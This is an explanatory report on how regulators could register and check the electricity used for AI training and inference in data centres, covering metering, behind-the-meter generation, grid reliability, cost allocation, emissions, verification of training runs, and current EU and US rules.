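# Registering and checking the energy used for AI training and inference

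## Power, energy and how a data centre gets its electricity

A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses and runs many computers. Companies use data centres to train artificial intelligence (AI) models and to run the trained models for users, both of which take a lot of electricity. Some regulators already collect figures on how much electricity data centres use. With a register of planned energy use, an operator would also declare in advance how much power and energy a site, a training run or a service would need, and the regulator would later compare the declaration with meter readings. Whether that comparison is meaningful depends on physical details, such as which side of a meter a generator is on.

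### Megawatts and megawatt-hours

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity at a given moment, and energy is the total it uses over a period. For large sites, power is usually measured in megawatts (MW, a million watts) and energy in megawatt-hours (MWh). A site that draws a steady 100 MW uses 100 MWh every hour, 2,400 MWh a day and 72,000 MWh in a 30-day month. Over a year it uses 876,000 MWh, or 0.876 terawatt-hours (TWh, a million MWh), the unit used for national totals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), 100 MW is roughly what 80,000 US households need.

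A declaration needs to state both power and energy. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that training one large AI model took 50,000 MWh. That run would take 2,000 hours, or about twelve weeks, at a steady 25 MW, but only about three weeks at 100 MW. A regulator who knew only the energy could not distinguish a cluster running for twelve weeks from one four times as large running for three, and one who knew only the power could not tell how much computing the operator had planned.

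### From the chips to the grid connection

Only part of the electricity that enters a data centre reaches the servers, storage and network equipment. This part is called the IT load. Most of the rest runs the cooling, and some is lost as heat in transformers and backup batteries. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead by dividing the facility's total energy by the energy of its IT load. A data centre that uses half its electricity for computing has a PUE of 2.

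Large sites have a much lower PUE. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, June 2026), the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's national estimate, puts the 2024 average at 1.45 for all US data centres and 1.145 for facilities serving AI equipment. Both values come from simulations of cooling systems. The difference matters when inferring a site's IT load from its utility bill. An AI site with a 100 MW IT load and a PUE of 1.145 draws 114.5 MW from the grid. An inspector who applied the national average to that reading would infer an IT load of 79 MW and miss about a fifth of the computing.

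Then there is the gap between what equipment could draw and what it does draw. A server's rated power is the maximum on the manufacturer's specification sheet, usually the sum of the limits for each component. Actual draw depends on how hard the server works and on how much it uses while doing nothing. Smith and colleagues calculate it this way:

average power = (utilisation × operating power) + ((1 − utilisation) × idle power)

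Suppose a server is rated at 10 kilowatts (kW, a thousand watts) but draws 8 kW when working and 2 kW when idle. At 80% utilisation, the laboratory's assumption for training, it averages 6.8 kW. At 20%, the laboratory's assumption for inference in 2030, it averages 3.2 kW. The same machine can therefore use about twice as much electricity for training as for inference, so an inventory of hardware is not enough to work out how much energy a site will need.

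Whole buildings have ratings too, and people in the industry tend to quote them as if they were consumption. Nameplate capacity is the IT load that a facility's electrical systems can serve. Interconnection capacity is the most power that the operator has asked the grid company to supply, including cooling and a safety margin. Smith warned in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a set of slides on the laboratory's previous estimate, that nameplate capacity does not necessarily relate directly to a facility's peak load, or to any value that could be converted into consumption. Operators fill a new building with servers gradually, and they often ask for a bigger connection than they need at first.

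Peak load is the highest power a site reaches in a period, and the load factor is its average load divided by that peak. A site with a 200 MW connection that peaks at 125 MW and averages 100 MW has a load factor of 80%, but on average it uses only 50% of its connection. Smith and colleagues use the second percentage to convert energy into grid capacity. Their central projection for 2030, 649 TWh, equals an average load of 74 gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). They assume that data centres use about half of their connections on average, which gives 148 GW of connections. They say the 50% is poorly documented, so the 148 GW is much less certain than the 649 TWh.

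### Training and inference

Training is the computation that produces or updates a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips running continuously for weeks or months, as *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes. The chips split one calculation between them and have to exchange results as they go, so they work in step.

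The resulting demand is high and fairly steady from hour to hour. Latif and colleagues measured it on a small scale in 2024, in work that the Congressional Research Service summarises. They trained a large model for eight hours on a server with eight graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI computing. The GPUs averaged 93% utilisation and the median draw was 7.92 kW. The run used 62 kilowatt-hours in total, close to the 63 that eight hours at the median draw would use.

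The load is much less steady from second to second. When thousands of chips pause together to exchange data, the load of the whole site can drop and then jump back. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, reports repeated swings of more than half of rated server capacity within a second in AI data centres. It attributes rapid swings to running models as well as training them. A meter that stores one reading every fifteen minutes would average out these swings.

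Inference is the computation that runs a finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks. Demand for it rises and falls with user activity, so operators have to install enough servers for the busiest periods, and much of the equipment is partly idle the rest of the time. Because requests are small and independent of one another, an operator can send them to whichever site has spare capacity. Tanner and colleagues describe a trial at an Oracle data centre in which software slowed or paused less urgent jobs and redirected inference requests to other regions. The site's power draw fell by 25% for three hours without a loss of service quality.

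The link between flat demand and training, and between wavy demand and inference, is only approximate. Operators sometimes schedule training for hours when power is plentiful, which makes its demand rise and fall, and many of the same servers can do either job. No one outside the companies knows the split with much confidence. Smith and colleagues, relying on the market research firm Omdia, assume that training took about 35% of the power drawn by AI servers in 2024 and will take roughly 20% in 2030. Tanner and colleagues mention estimates that inference accounts for as much as 80–90% of AI computing. The two sets of figures need not conflict, because computing and power are different quantities, but neither is based on metering across the industry.

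### Four ways to supply a site

A utility, the company that sells electricity over the public grid, normally installs a meter where its lines enter the customer's property. The meter's reading depends on what else is supplying the site. The table uses the example of a data centre with a steady total load of 100 MW, including cooling.

| Supply | Reading on the utility's meter | Where the rest would show up |
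|---|---|---|
| Grid only | 100 MW | There is no rest |
| Grid with backup generators | 100 MW normally, 0 MW while the generators carry the whole site | Generator meters and fuel records for those hours |
| Grid with 70 MW of behind-the-meter generation | 30 MW | Meters on the generators |
| Off-grid | No reading, because there is no connection | The operator's own meters, or a fuel supplier's delivery records |

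If backup generators, commonly diesel, run only during power cuts and tests, the utility's annual total still covers nearly all the electricity a data centre uses. Backup batteries at a grid-only site affect the total's accuracy even less, because the electricity that charges them has already passed through the utility's meter.

Behind-the-meter generation makes the utility's reading understate a data centre's power use. This is power made on the customer's side of the utility's meter, for example by gas turbines, so the meter records only what the grid supplies to cover the shortfall. In the table's example, the utility would accurately report supplying 30 MW to a 100 MW data centre. The reading would also fall if the operator started another turbine, even if the computers' workload stayed the same. A contract to buy power from a distant wind farm does not lower the reading, because the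 data centre's electricity still arrives over the grid and through the meter, however the company's sustainability report accounts for it.

An off-grid site has its own generation and no connection to the public grid, so the utility has nothing to report. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site natural gas generation to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, although it stresses that most data centre operators prefer a grid connection.

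Who owns a meter matters, as well as where it is placed. A utility bills from its own meter, so it has a commercial reason to keep that meter accurate. Meters on generators, cooling plant and server rows usually belong to the operator, whose declaration a regulator would be checking. Even when the grid is the only supply, the utility's meter gives one total for the whole site and does not separate computing from cooling, let alone training from inference.

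### How much electricity data centres use

Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centres, excluding cryptocurrency mining, used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. That is an average of about 22 GW. In their central projection, consumption grows by 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, and reaches 11.8% of US electricity in 2030. Their range for 2030 consumption is 521 to 843 TWh.

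The IEA estimates that data centres worldwide consumed 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before. Consumption at AI-focused data centres rose by 50%. Data centres used about 1.7% of the world's electricity, based on the total of 28,600 TWh in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The agency projects that they will consume 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world total. In the US, however, data centres accounted for around half of the increase in electricity consumption in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*.

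The laboratory estimates the US total from market researchers' figures for how many servers and AI chips manufacturers have shipped, which are partly estimates, rather than from meter readings. It assumes each AI server is retired after five years, then multiplies the number still running by an average power draw, the 8,760 hours in a year and a modelled PUE. Some inputs rest on measurements, such as the assumption that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power, which is based on tests at Brookhaven National Laboratory. But industry experts told the team that idle draw in commercial use might reach 50%. The utilisation figures for inference come from conversations with experts, and there is hardly any measured data to check them against. Raising both idle draw and inference utilisation from 20% to 30% adds more than a fifth to the projection for 2030.

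The IEA's world total is best read as a similar kind of estimate. Smith and colleagues say the method behind the agency's 2025 projection is broadly consistent with their own. Yet their figure for the United States alone in 2030 is more than two-thirds of the agency's figure for the whole world, largely because such forecasts are very sensitive to assumptions about chip shipments.

Voluntary surveys of data centre operators have not worked well so far in the United States. The Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics office, ran a pilot survey of 50 data centres and got nine replies, according to the Congressional Research Service.

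### Completeness and correctness

Replacing these estimates with a register of filings would require separate checks that every relevant site is registered (completeness) and that each registered site does what it declared (correctness).

An operator that declares 40 MW and draws 60 MW fails on correctness, and a meter in the right place will show it. A meter in the wrong place can miss such a failure. For example, if a site declares 30 MW, takes 30 MW from the grid and generates another 70 MW behind the meter, the utility's records will match its declaration. An operator that builds an off-grid data centre without telling anyone causes a failure of completeness. Checking the registered sites, however carefully, will not reveal it, because all of their declarations may be accurate.

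Comparing the sum of all declarations with a national estimate cannot show whether the declarations are complete, because the estimates are too imprecise. The laboratory's previous edition put US consumption in 2023 at 176 TWh, while the growth rate in the new edition implies about 168 TWh for the same year. The 8 TWh difference equals the annual consumption of about nine data centres drawing 100 MW continuously. It arose because the researchers revised their figures for chip shipments and their assumptions about inference servers.

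## Why a regulator would register planned energy use

A regulator could make operators declare how much energy they plan to use for four main reasons. Grid operators need to keep supply and demand in balance, utility regulators need to decide who pays for new power lines and plants, environmental agencies need to know what a site will emit, and some AI researchers want governments to hear about large training runs before they start. Someone could accept one of these reasons and reject the others, and they call for different data.

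### Keeping the grid reliable

A power grid has to match supply to demand from moment to moment, so grid operators forecast demand and keep some power plants in reserve. Forecasting is fairly easy for homes and shops, because millions of small choices average out. It is much harder for a data centre, a single customer that can draw as much power as a city and whose load depends on schedules that only its operator knows. Grid operators can plan for data centres only if the companies running them share those schedules.

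In 2024 a transmission outage in Virginia disturbed the grid's voltage, and protective equipment at 60 data centres disconnected them and switched them to their own generators. Grid operators suddenly lost about 1,500 MW of demand, an average of 25 MW per site, and had to cut the output of power plants quickly to prevent wider outages (Maksimov, *Information Is Power*). The Texas grid has had a loss of about the same size. The Virginia grid held, but *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* (Behr, 2026) reports that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the not-for-profit body that monitors the grid's security, thinks the same incident at a cluster of much larger sites could cause cascading shutdowns.

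The sudden load swings of AI training can cause trouble even when no equipment has failed. A large data centre's load can fall by 300 MW within moments and climb back just as fast. According to NERC, data centre operators typically do not warn grid operators of these swings in advance. The swings can set off oscillations that damage the turbine shafts of nearby power plants. Julia Matevosyan, chief engineer of the Energy Systems Integration Group, a research association of grid experts, told Behr that nobody understands well where the limit is.

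The industry says it is already dealing with this through engineering and cooperation. Dion Harris of Nvidia said the company's Blackwell chips smooth out the swings. The Data Center Coalition, which represents the largest operators, said power companies and data centres had shared more information since the incidents in Virginia and Texas, and that this had helped prevent new ones. But smoother chips would not stop 60 sites from disconnecting at once, and a grid operator cannot plan for a site's equipment without knowing what it is. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, argues against capping data centres' electricity use, but it calls the swings a valid concern in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*.

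A register of planned energy would have done little on its own to prevent the Virginia incident. All 60 sites could have declared their megawatts accurately and still dropped off together, because the outcome depended on how their protective equipment responded to the voltage. A swing that lasts a second also wouldn't show up in a monthly total in MWh. Maksimov therefore wants much more data, including protection settings, models of how the load behaves, and consumption profiles filed a day ahead. She also wants separate figures for training and inference, because the two put different strains on the grid. At present, operators mostly give the utility their peak demand when they apply for a connection.

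Even so, a grid operator can use the planned peak to see how much load in one area could vanish at once. In May 2026 NERC issued its highest level of alert about data centres, and the first action it urged grid companies to take was collecting detailed information about these loads.

### Charging the customers who cause the cost

Utilities recover the cost of power lines and substations through their rates, often over decades. Regulators generally try to follow cost causation, the principle that customers should pay in proportion to the costs they impose. To apply it to new capacity, regulators have to know who needs the capacity before the utility builds it. If a utility builds 200 MW of capacity because a developer asked for it, and the site ends up drawing 100 MW, other customers will probably pay for the unused half unless the developer has committed to paying for it.

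Developers often request more power than they will use. ITIF describes companies that file overlapping requests for one project in several places while they look for a site, then withdraw the ones they do not want. Engineers have to study each request as if it were real. A register that tied each project to a single declaration would let planners count each project only once.

Mistaken demand forecasts can raise household bills before anything is built. PJM, which runs the grid in the US mid-Atlantic, pays power plants a fee, based on forecast demand, to be available in future years. The fee rose 9.3-fold in the 2025–26 cycle, which SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated would add $25 to $30 to the average household's monthly bill. Texas pays generators only for the electricity they deliver, and SemiAnalysis projected no comparable increase there, although data centres are growing quickly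 in both regions. ITIF concludes that market design, not data centre demand, raises household bills.

A comparison of two regions is limited evidence for that conclusion, because they differ in more than how they pay power plants. If ITIF is right, though, a bad forecast costs households in PJM money, which makes good information about planned load more valuable. The weaker premise is that developers would declare their plans honestly. A developer that wants to keep its options open has a reason to overstate its planned load, and a registration requirement alone would not change that, though financial penalties might. Federal regulators raised the penalties for withdrawing connection requests in 2023, and the queues shrank the next year for the first time in years, even though, by ITIF's account, underlying demand had not fallen much.

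### Accounting for pollution and emissions

A data centre's emissions depend on how much electricity it uses and how that electricity is made, so an environmental agency needs to know both. A site that runs 70 MW of its own gas turbines all year generates 613,200 MWh, none of which the utility's meter records. If the turbines emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, a plausible figure for gas, the site emits about 245,000 tonnes a year. Such sites may become common. ITIF cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that operators could generate up to 30% of the power for new data centre demand themselves by 2030, up from less than 5% in 2023. A declaration filed in advance would let the agency assess the turbines before the operator installs them.

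An annual total is enough for carbon dioxide, because its warming effect does not depend on the hour of release. Timing matters for generator exhaust, because people living nearby breathe it when it is released. The 60 Virginia sites switched to their own generators at the same time, which an annual figure would not show.

ITIF mainly objects that electricity consumption is not a harm in itself. In its view, consumption becomes a policy problem only when it leads to a specific failure, such as higher household bills, a less reliable grid or environmental damage. A site's total energy use doesn't show whether the site is wasteful or productive, so ITIF would rather have the government develop measures of energy per unit of work, such as how much text a model produces per joule. It also points out that data centres will account for less than a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand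 between 2024 and 2030.

ITIF is right about the principle, and all four arguments are consistent with it. But every harm on its list depends partly on total energy use. If an operator halves the energy it uses per request but serves three times as many requests, its emissions still rise by half. The global share is also little comfort locally, since data centres caused around half of the growth in US consumption in 2025. The objection does rule out a register that collects only one annual total per site, because nobody could tell from that number whether any harm had occurred.

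### Overseeing large training runs

The fourth argument is the most ambitious, and it has more steps:

1. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and more capable models may be more dangerous.
2. Governments may therefore want to inspect or limit the largest training runs, and under an international agreement each would want evidence that the others were complying.
3. The largest runs need thousands of chips for weeks or months, which takes a lot of electricity.
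4. People outside the company can measure that electricity.
5. So electricity readings can help to check declared runs and to reveal undeclared ones.

The third premise is well supported for the largest runs. According to SemiAnalysis, a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10.2 kW in normal operation, so 100,000 of these chips need roughly 128 MW, not counting cooling. The fourth premise is the main reason electricity appeals to regulators. Utilities already meter it, and an inspector can read a meter without trusting the operator's software or seeing its code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and rates site-level power monitoring as usable today, at least for coarse detection.

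Researchers have become more modest about what monitoring electricity use can reveal. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) listed energy monitoring among ten methods for detecting violations. They grouped it with satellite imagery as a method one country could use without another's permission. The monitoring country could obtain grid data through espionage or measure grid activity with its own devices. It would then convert the energy used into an approximate number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps researchers count to measure training computation. As a precedent, they cited economists who used energy consumption to question China's reported growth. They warned that coarse readings might catch only large violations.

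Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argued for tracking chips through their supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. They thought classifying a chip's activity from its power consumption would probably be difficult if a well-resourced state was trying to mislead inspectors, but could be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code.

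*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower use for power meters, within a scheme of six "layers" that also includes security features in chips, whistleblowers and intelligence work. An operator would declare its workloads, and inspectors would rerun samples of them to confirm that they were genuine. Meters would help to estimate how much computing the data centre had done in total. The declared workloads should account for nearly all of it, and a large remainder would need an explanation.

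There is no simple way to calculate computation from power use. Baker and colleagues note that a chip can work at anything from below 1% to around 90% of its maximum rate, depending on the task and how well engineers have written the software. Suppose a company declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s, which can each do at most 989 trillion operations a second at a common level of precision. If inspectors assume that the chips ran at half that rate, the run should have taken 5.6 million chip-hours, but the meters indicate 7 million. The extra 1.4 million would be enough to train a second, undeclared model with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but an honest company would also need them if its chips ran at 40% of the maximum instead of 50%. Baker and colleagues suggest using realistic assumptions about efficiency, and giving operators technical help to reach that efficiency, so that honest companies do not trigger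 false alarms.

By November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) had written a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval, and the report filed beforehand would include the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Governments would also register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and update the register every 90 days. The draft does not list planned energy use as required information for the report or the register.

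Electricity use can help a regulator find chips. Scher and colleagues consider data centres with the capacity of more than 100,000 H100s hard to hide, because of their size and power draw. They think intelligence services could probably find sites a tenth as large. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. Using the SemiAnalysis figure, a cluster of 16 H100s draws about 20 kW, roughly as much as 16 American homes, which is too little to find in grid data. Even banned training runs can use little energy. At half the chips' maximum rate, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700 MWh before cooling, which a 100 MW site uses in around seven hours. An annual energy total would therefore not help enforce this draft's limit, though it would be of some help with a limit set near the size of today's largest runs.

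A regulator also cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing by power use alone. Ansari gives climate simulation, molecular dynamics and financial modelling as examples of such computing. As of April 2026, Ansari knew of no published study of how often power-based detection would raise false alarms. Harack, Trager and colleagues say in *Verification for International AI Governance* that coarse power readings reveal very little about the computation but can help expose data centres that a state has failed to disclose.

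With a register, the operator declares what the site is doing, so the meter does not have to identify the work. The power reading limits how much computing the site can be doing. A site drawing 5 MW, for example, is not running 100,000 H100s, whatever its operator declares. The reading does not show what the computing is for, but if a laboratory declares climate simulations, inspectors can confirm it by other means, such as examining the code.

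It seems sensible to have operators declare their chips and FLOP, and to use energy to check those declarations. Chips and FLOP are more direct measures than energy, and FLOP is what rules on training usually limit. But the FLOP figures come from the operators, and Ansari finds that none of the EU, the US and the UK has established an independent technical means of checking them. Counters built into the chips could do it, but Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. A chip register doesn't show whether the chips are in use, but metered power use differs between a hall of idle chips and an identical hall in the middle of a training run.

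### Why ask in advance, and at what cost

Figures filed in advance give a regulator time to act, although last year's meter readings would serve some of these purposes fairly well. Companies often build data centres faster than utilities can upgrade the grid, so by the time the consumption appears in statistics, it is too late to plan for it. The deadline is stricter for training runs, because a regulator who learns about a dangerous model after the company has trained it can no longer prevent the training.

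A declaration also gives the regulator something to compare with later power readings. Suppose an operator declares a training run of twelve weeks at 25 MW, and in week sixteen the site is still drawing 25 MW. Comparing the reading with the declaration shows that the run should have ended by then, so the regulator can ask why the power use has continued. The run may be late, the operator may have switched the servers to inference, or a second run may have begun. Most departures will be innocent, since plans change, so a departure is a reason to ask and not proof of a violation. The method also depends on declarations being reasonably close to what operators need. If an operator declares twice what it needs, a grid planner will build too much capacity, and an inspector will have a figure that the site will never exceed.

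The burden of reporting grows with the level of detail. Baker and colleagues think a few standard electricity meters might cover a whole data centre, whereas measuring each AI chip precisely could mean altering the servers and adding thousands of devices. They also warn that verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise power. Few companies publish comprehensive figures on their data centres' electricity use, because they consider the details proprietary.

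One reply is to start with what the utility already meters and to exempt small sites. Another, from Maksimov, is for the government's statistics office to combine and anonymise the figures before publishing them. That would protect companies from their competitors, but grid operators and inspectors would still need figures for individual sites, so the rules for collecting data would have to differ from the rules for publishing it.

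Voluntary reporting can leave a government without the figures it needs, though it would be cheaper. Maksimov compares the present situation to the 1973 oil embargo, when the US government relied on data that energy companies chose to provide and could not tell how bad the shortage was. Congress responded by creating agencies to collect the figures. One of them, now the Energy Information Administration, launched a voluntary pilot survey of 196 data centre operators in March 2026, and its head has said the answers will help shape a mandatory national survey.

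Secrecy is harder to settle because the purposes require different amounts of it. People living near a gas turbine have a good claim to know what it emits. But a company's schedule of training runs would be valuable to its rivals, and Harack and colleagues point out that detailed information about a country's power infrastructure is strategically sensitive. A register designed for one purpose in this table could easily fail at another.

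| Purpose | Detail needed | How often | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid reliability | Peak load, speed of load changes and protection settings at each site | Before connection, then a day ahead and in real time | Grid operators see everything; the public sees regional totals |
| Charging customers | Capacity requested, start date, financial commitment, then actual peak | Before the utility builds, then every billing period | The utility and its regulator see each site; totals can be public |
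| Pollution and emissions | MWh from each source, fuel burned and generator hours | Yearly for carbon dioxide, hourly for local air pollution | Mostly public |
| Oversight of training | Planned FLOP, chips, power and duration of each large run | Before each run, then throughout it | Confidential to inspectors |

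## What current and proposed rules require

As of early December 2026, most rules on data centre energy require operators to report how much energy a site used in the previous year. The few that cover future activity deal with buildings, grid connections or the size of a training run in FLOP. None of the main rules requires a company to state in advance how much electricity it will use to train or run an AI model.

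### The European Union

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, covers every data centre with at least 500 kW of installed IT power, except those used only for defence or civil protection. Owners and operators must report each May on the previous calendar year. A 2024 European Commission regulation lists the figures they must supply, including installed IT power, total energy use, energy used by IT equipment, water use, reused waste heat and renewable energy, with renewable power generated on site reported separately.

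The Commission publishes totals for each country and the EU as a whole, and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. Operators are also supposed to publish data about their own sites, but they can leave out trade secrets. Each member state sets its own penalties.

Operators report data traffic and server capacity, but they do not have to say what their computers were doing. The operator of a hall that trained one model all year would fill in the same fields as the operator of a hall that served web pages. The directive also requires developers of new sites above 1 MW to work out whether anyone nearby could use the waste heat. That calculation needs an estimate of the site's future power, but its purpose is to heat buildings.

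The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sets energy documentation rules for models rather than buildings. The rules apply to providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, such as large language models. Since August 2025, these providers have had to keep technical documentation for new models, including known or estimated energy consumption. They must give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, on request. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025, and most open-source models are exempt. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

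A voluntary code of practice adds some detail. Companies that follow it record the energy used for training in MWh, to at least two significant figures. For inference, they record the computation a standard task takes, but the AI Office cannot work out from this how much electricity the model uses once millions of people are using it.

The training energy figure is an independent check on FLOP only if it comes from a meter. A company that does not know how much energy it used to train a model may estimate it from the computing resources used. If the company understates its training computation by half and derives the energy from that number, the energy figure will also be half what it should be, and the two figures will agree.

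The Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training computation reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The legislators reasoned that companies allocate chips to a large run well before it ends, so they can tell beforehand whether it will reach this threshold. The EU can therefore learn of a very large run while it is still going on. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses about 7,000 MWh, not counting cooling, on H100 chips working at half their maximum rate. But the provider does not have to state the run's power (MW), energy use (MWh) or site in the notice.

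The Commission is still working out how to measure AI's energy use. In April 2026 it consulted on methods and on a rating for data centres, and a proposal for a labelling scheme followed in September. Neither the rating nor the labelling scheme is binding yet. Both would grade a data centre on how it runs, so even once adopted they would add little information about a training run that has not begun.

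### The American survey

The United States has no equivalent of the directive. According to the Congressional Research Service, no legally binding energy standards apply explicitly to how private companies run data centres. The government has started by trying to find out how much electricity the centres use.

In March 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA) began voluntary pilots, using web surveys in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It asked each of the 196 companies to report on at least one data centre. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren the next month, the EIA (2026) said the pilots had to be voluntary under the type of federal clearance it was using. The questions covered annual electricity consumption, PUE, servers, cooling and power generated behind the meter. To reduce the burden, the EIA asked only some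 of the questions about each site. It planned a second round in at least three more states, to finish by the end of September, and then a mandatory national survey.

On 27 November the EIA published a notice proposing the national survey, Form EIA-872, the Data Center Energy Consumption Survey. *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports its terms. The survey would cover every US data centre with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW. The agency expects about 1,400 filers, each reporting once a year on the previous year. The survey would first run in 2027, and the agency would publish only aggregate figures. A data centre can be a whole building or a marked-off part of one, together with its cooling and backup batteries. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling also counts, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026).

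The EIA estimates the total burden at 12,200 hours and $1,158,268 a year, or under nine hours and about $830 per filing. A site that draws a steady 1 MW probably spends several hundred thousand dollars a year on electricity, so the cost of filling in the form is a weak argument against it, at least with questions of this kind.

The notice leaves open whether companies will have to answer, according to Voltgrid News, and does not itemise the questions. The April letter points towards a mandatory survey, but the new form would be part of the agency's statistics on commercial buildings, and the existing survey of those buildings is voluntary for their owners. The choice matters a lot because few data centres answered the EIA's earlier voluntary pilot. The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and the form then needs approval from the White House's budget office.

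Even a mandatory version of the survey would record only past consumption. An operator would tell the EIA in 2027 what a site used in 2026. If the operator planned to triple the site's load in 2028, the increase would not appear in the survey as proposed until 2029.

### Asking the utilities instead

A bill in Congress, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), would use a different source for its figures: utilities. The bill is nearly 500 pages long and mostly about faster permits for energy projects. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) cites a fact sheet from Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's sponsors, which says utilities would have to report the electricity they sell to data centres separately. According to 商傳媒, they would report it on Form EIA-861, which the EIA would have to revise to include computing sites.

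The Senate advanced the bill, S. 5653, in a procedural vote of 73 to 25 on 9 November, according to the National Association of Counties (NACo), and passed it 62 to 33 ten days later. The House passed the bill on 1 December. The vote was 249 to 176, according to Boudreaux (2026) in *Federal bill boosting energy grid, data center buildout heads to Trump's desk*. Blum (2026) calls the bill milestone legislation in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*. On 2 December, it was on its way to the president for signature.

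Utilities report their sales each year on Form 861, one of ten surveys that the EIA (2025) uses to track the production, delivery and sale of electricity. Utilities already have to file it, so the change would produce figures for data centres without requiring data centres to report anything. This would make it much harder for an uncooperative company to stay out of the statistics.

Utilities can report only the power they sell, so their figures would omit any power a site generates with its own turbines. Form EIA-872 could capture that power if it keeps the pilot surveys' question about on-site generation. Having both returns would also help statisticians check the data, because they could compare operators' reported purchases with utilities' reported sales.

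The EIA already collects construction plans through another of the ten surveys, Form 860, on which owners of power plants list the generators they intend to build as well as the ones they have. A planned 70 MW gas turbine can therefore appear in a federal register years before it runs, while the data centre that will use its power has no such entry. There may be good reasons to treat data centres differently, since their developers abandon projects easily and guard their plans from rivals, but power plant developers also cancel projects and must still report them.

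### Planned load at the grid connection

Every year, the larger American grid companies file ten-year forecasts of peak demand and energy with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets. The forecasts cover whole planning areas, so a reader cannot pick out a single data centre.

Regulators are starting to require information about individual sites. 商傳媒 reports that FERC has approved a requirement for utilities in PJM to report customers of 50 MW or more to a large-load list. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) describes an October filing at FERC in which the Department of Energy argued for continuously tracking whether a project enters service or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled". The department wants to make the right customers pay for new power plants. The same tracking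 would give a regulator something very close to a declaration that operators have to keep up to date, at least for power.

The reliability rules are at an earlier stage. NERC's May 2026 alert was Level 3, which means grid companies must reply and say what they have done, but NERC cannot enforce the recommended actions the way it enforces its standards. It has since submitted proposed standards for computing loads to FERC. According to 商傳媒, these would apply to data centres of at least 50 MW supplied at 100 kilovolts or more, the voltage of the main transmission network.

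In June, FERC ruled on how large loads connect to the grid. One commissioner, David LaCerte, warned that the agency would dictate solutions if regional grid operators failed to address the problems it had identified. LaCerte described this as the agency's duty and said it was not a threat (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). By July, FERC had set a timeline that Marshall and Tamborrino (2026) call speedy in *FERC sets speedy timeline to address data centers' risks to grid reliability*. BAAJA will add to FERC's duties, and McCarthy (2026) writes in *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?* that the main question for the commission is which of them to take up first.

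Texas already regulates planned load through Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, which covers customers who request a new or larger connection of 75 MW or more. They must tell the utility whether they are pursuing a similar request elsewhere in the state, disclose their backup generators and pay at least $100,000 towards the first study. The first requirement addresses the problem of companies filing the same project in several places, but it doesn't cover requests in other states.

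Contracts may do more than any of these rules to make companies commit to a figure for their power use. Some utilities have special tariffs, meaning published prices and terms, for very large customers. *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* (Martucci, 2026) cites research from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory showing that such tariffs have multiplied since early 2025. A ramp schedule fixes how much power the customer will take as the site fills up, for example 50 MW in the first year, 100 MW in the second and 200 MW from the third. An exit fee and an upfront payment mean that a developer who promises 200 MW and then withdraws loses money.

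These tariffs address the worry that developers will overstate their plans, but the customer commits only to an amount of capacity. The customer does not have to say how many MWh it will use or whether it will use them to train models. The average size threshold for these tariffs has also risen, so they cover fewer of the smaller sites.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have introduced many other bills on data centres. None of those below had passed by early December, and any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

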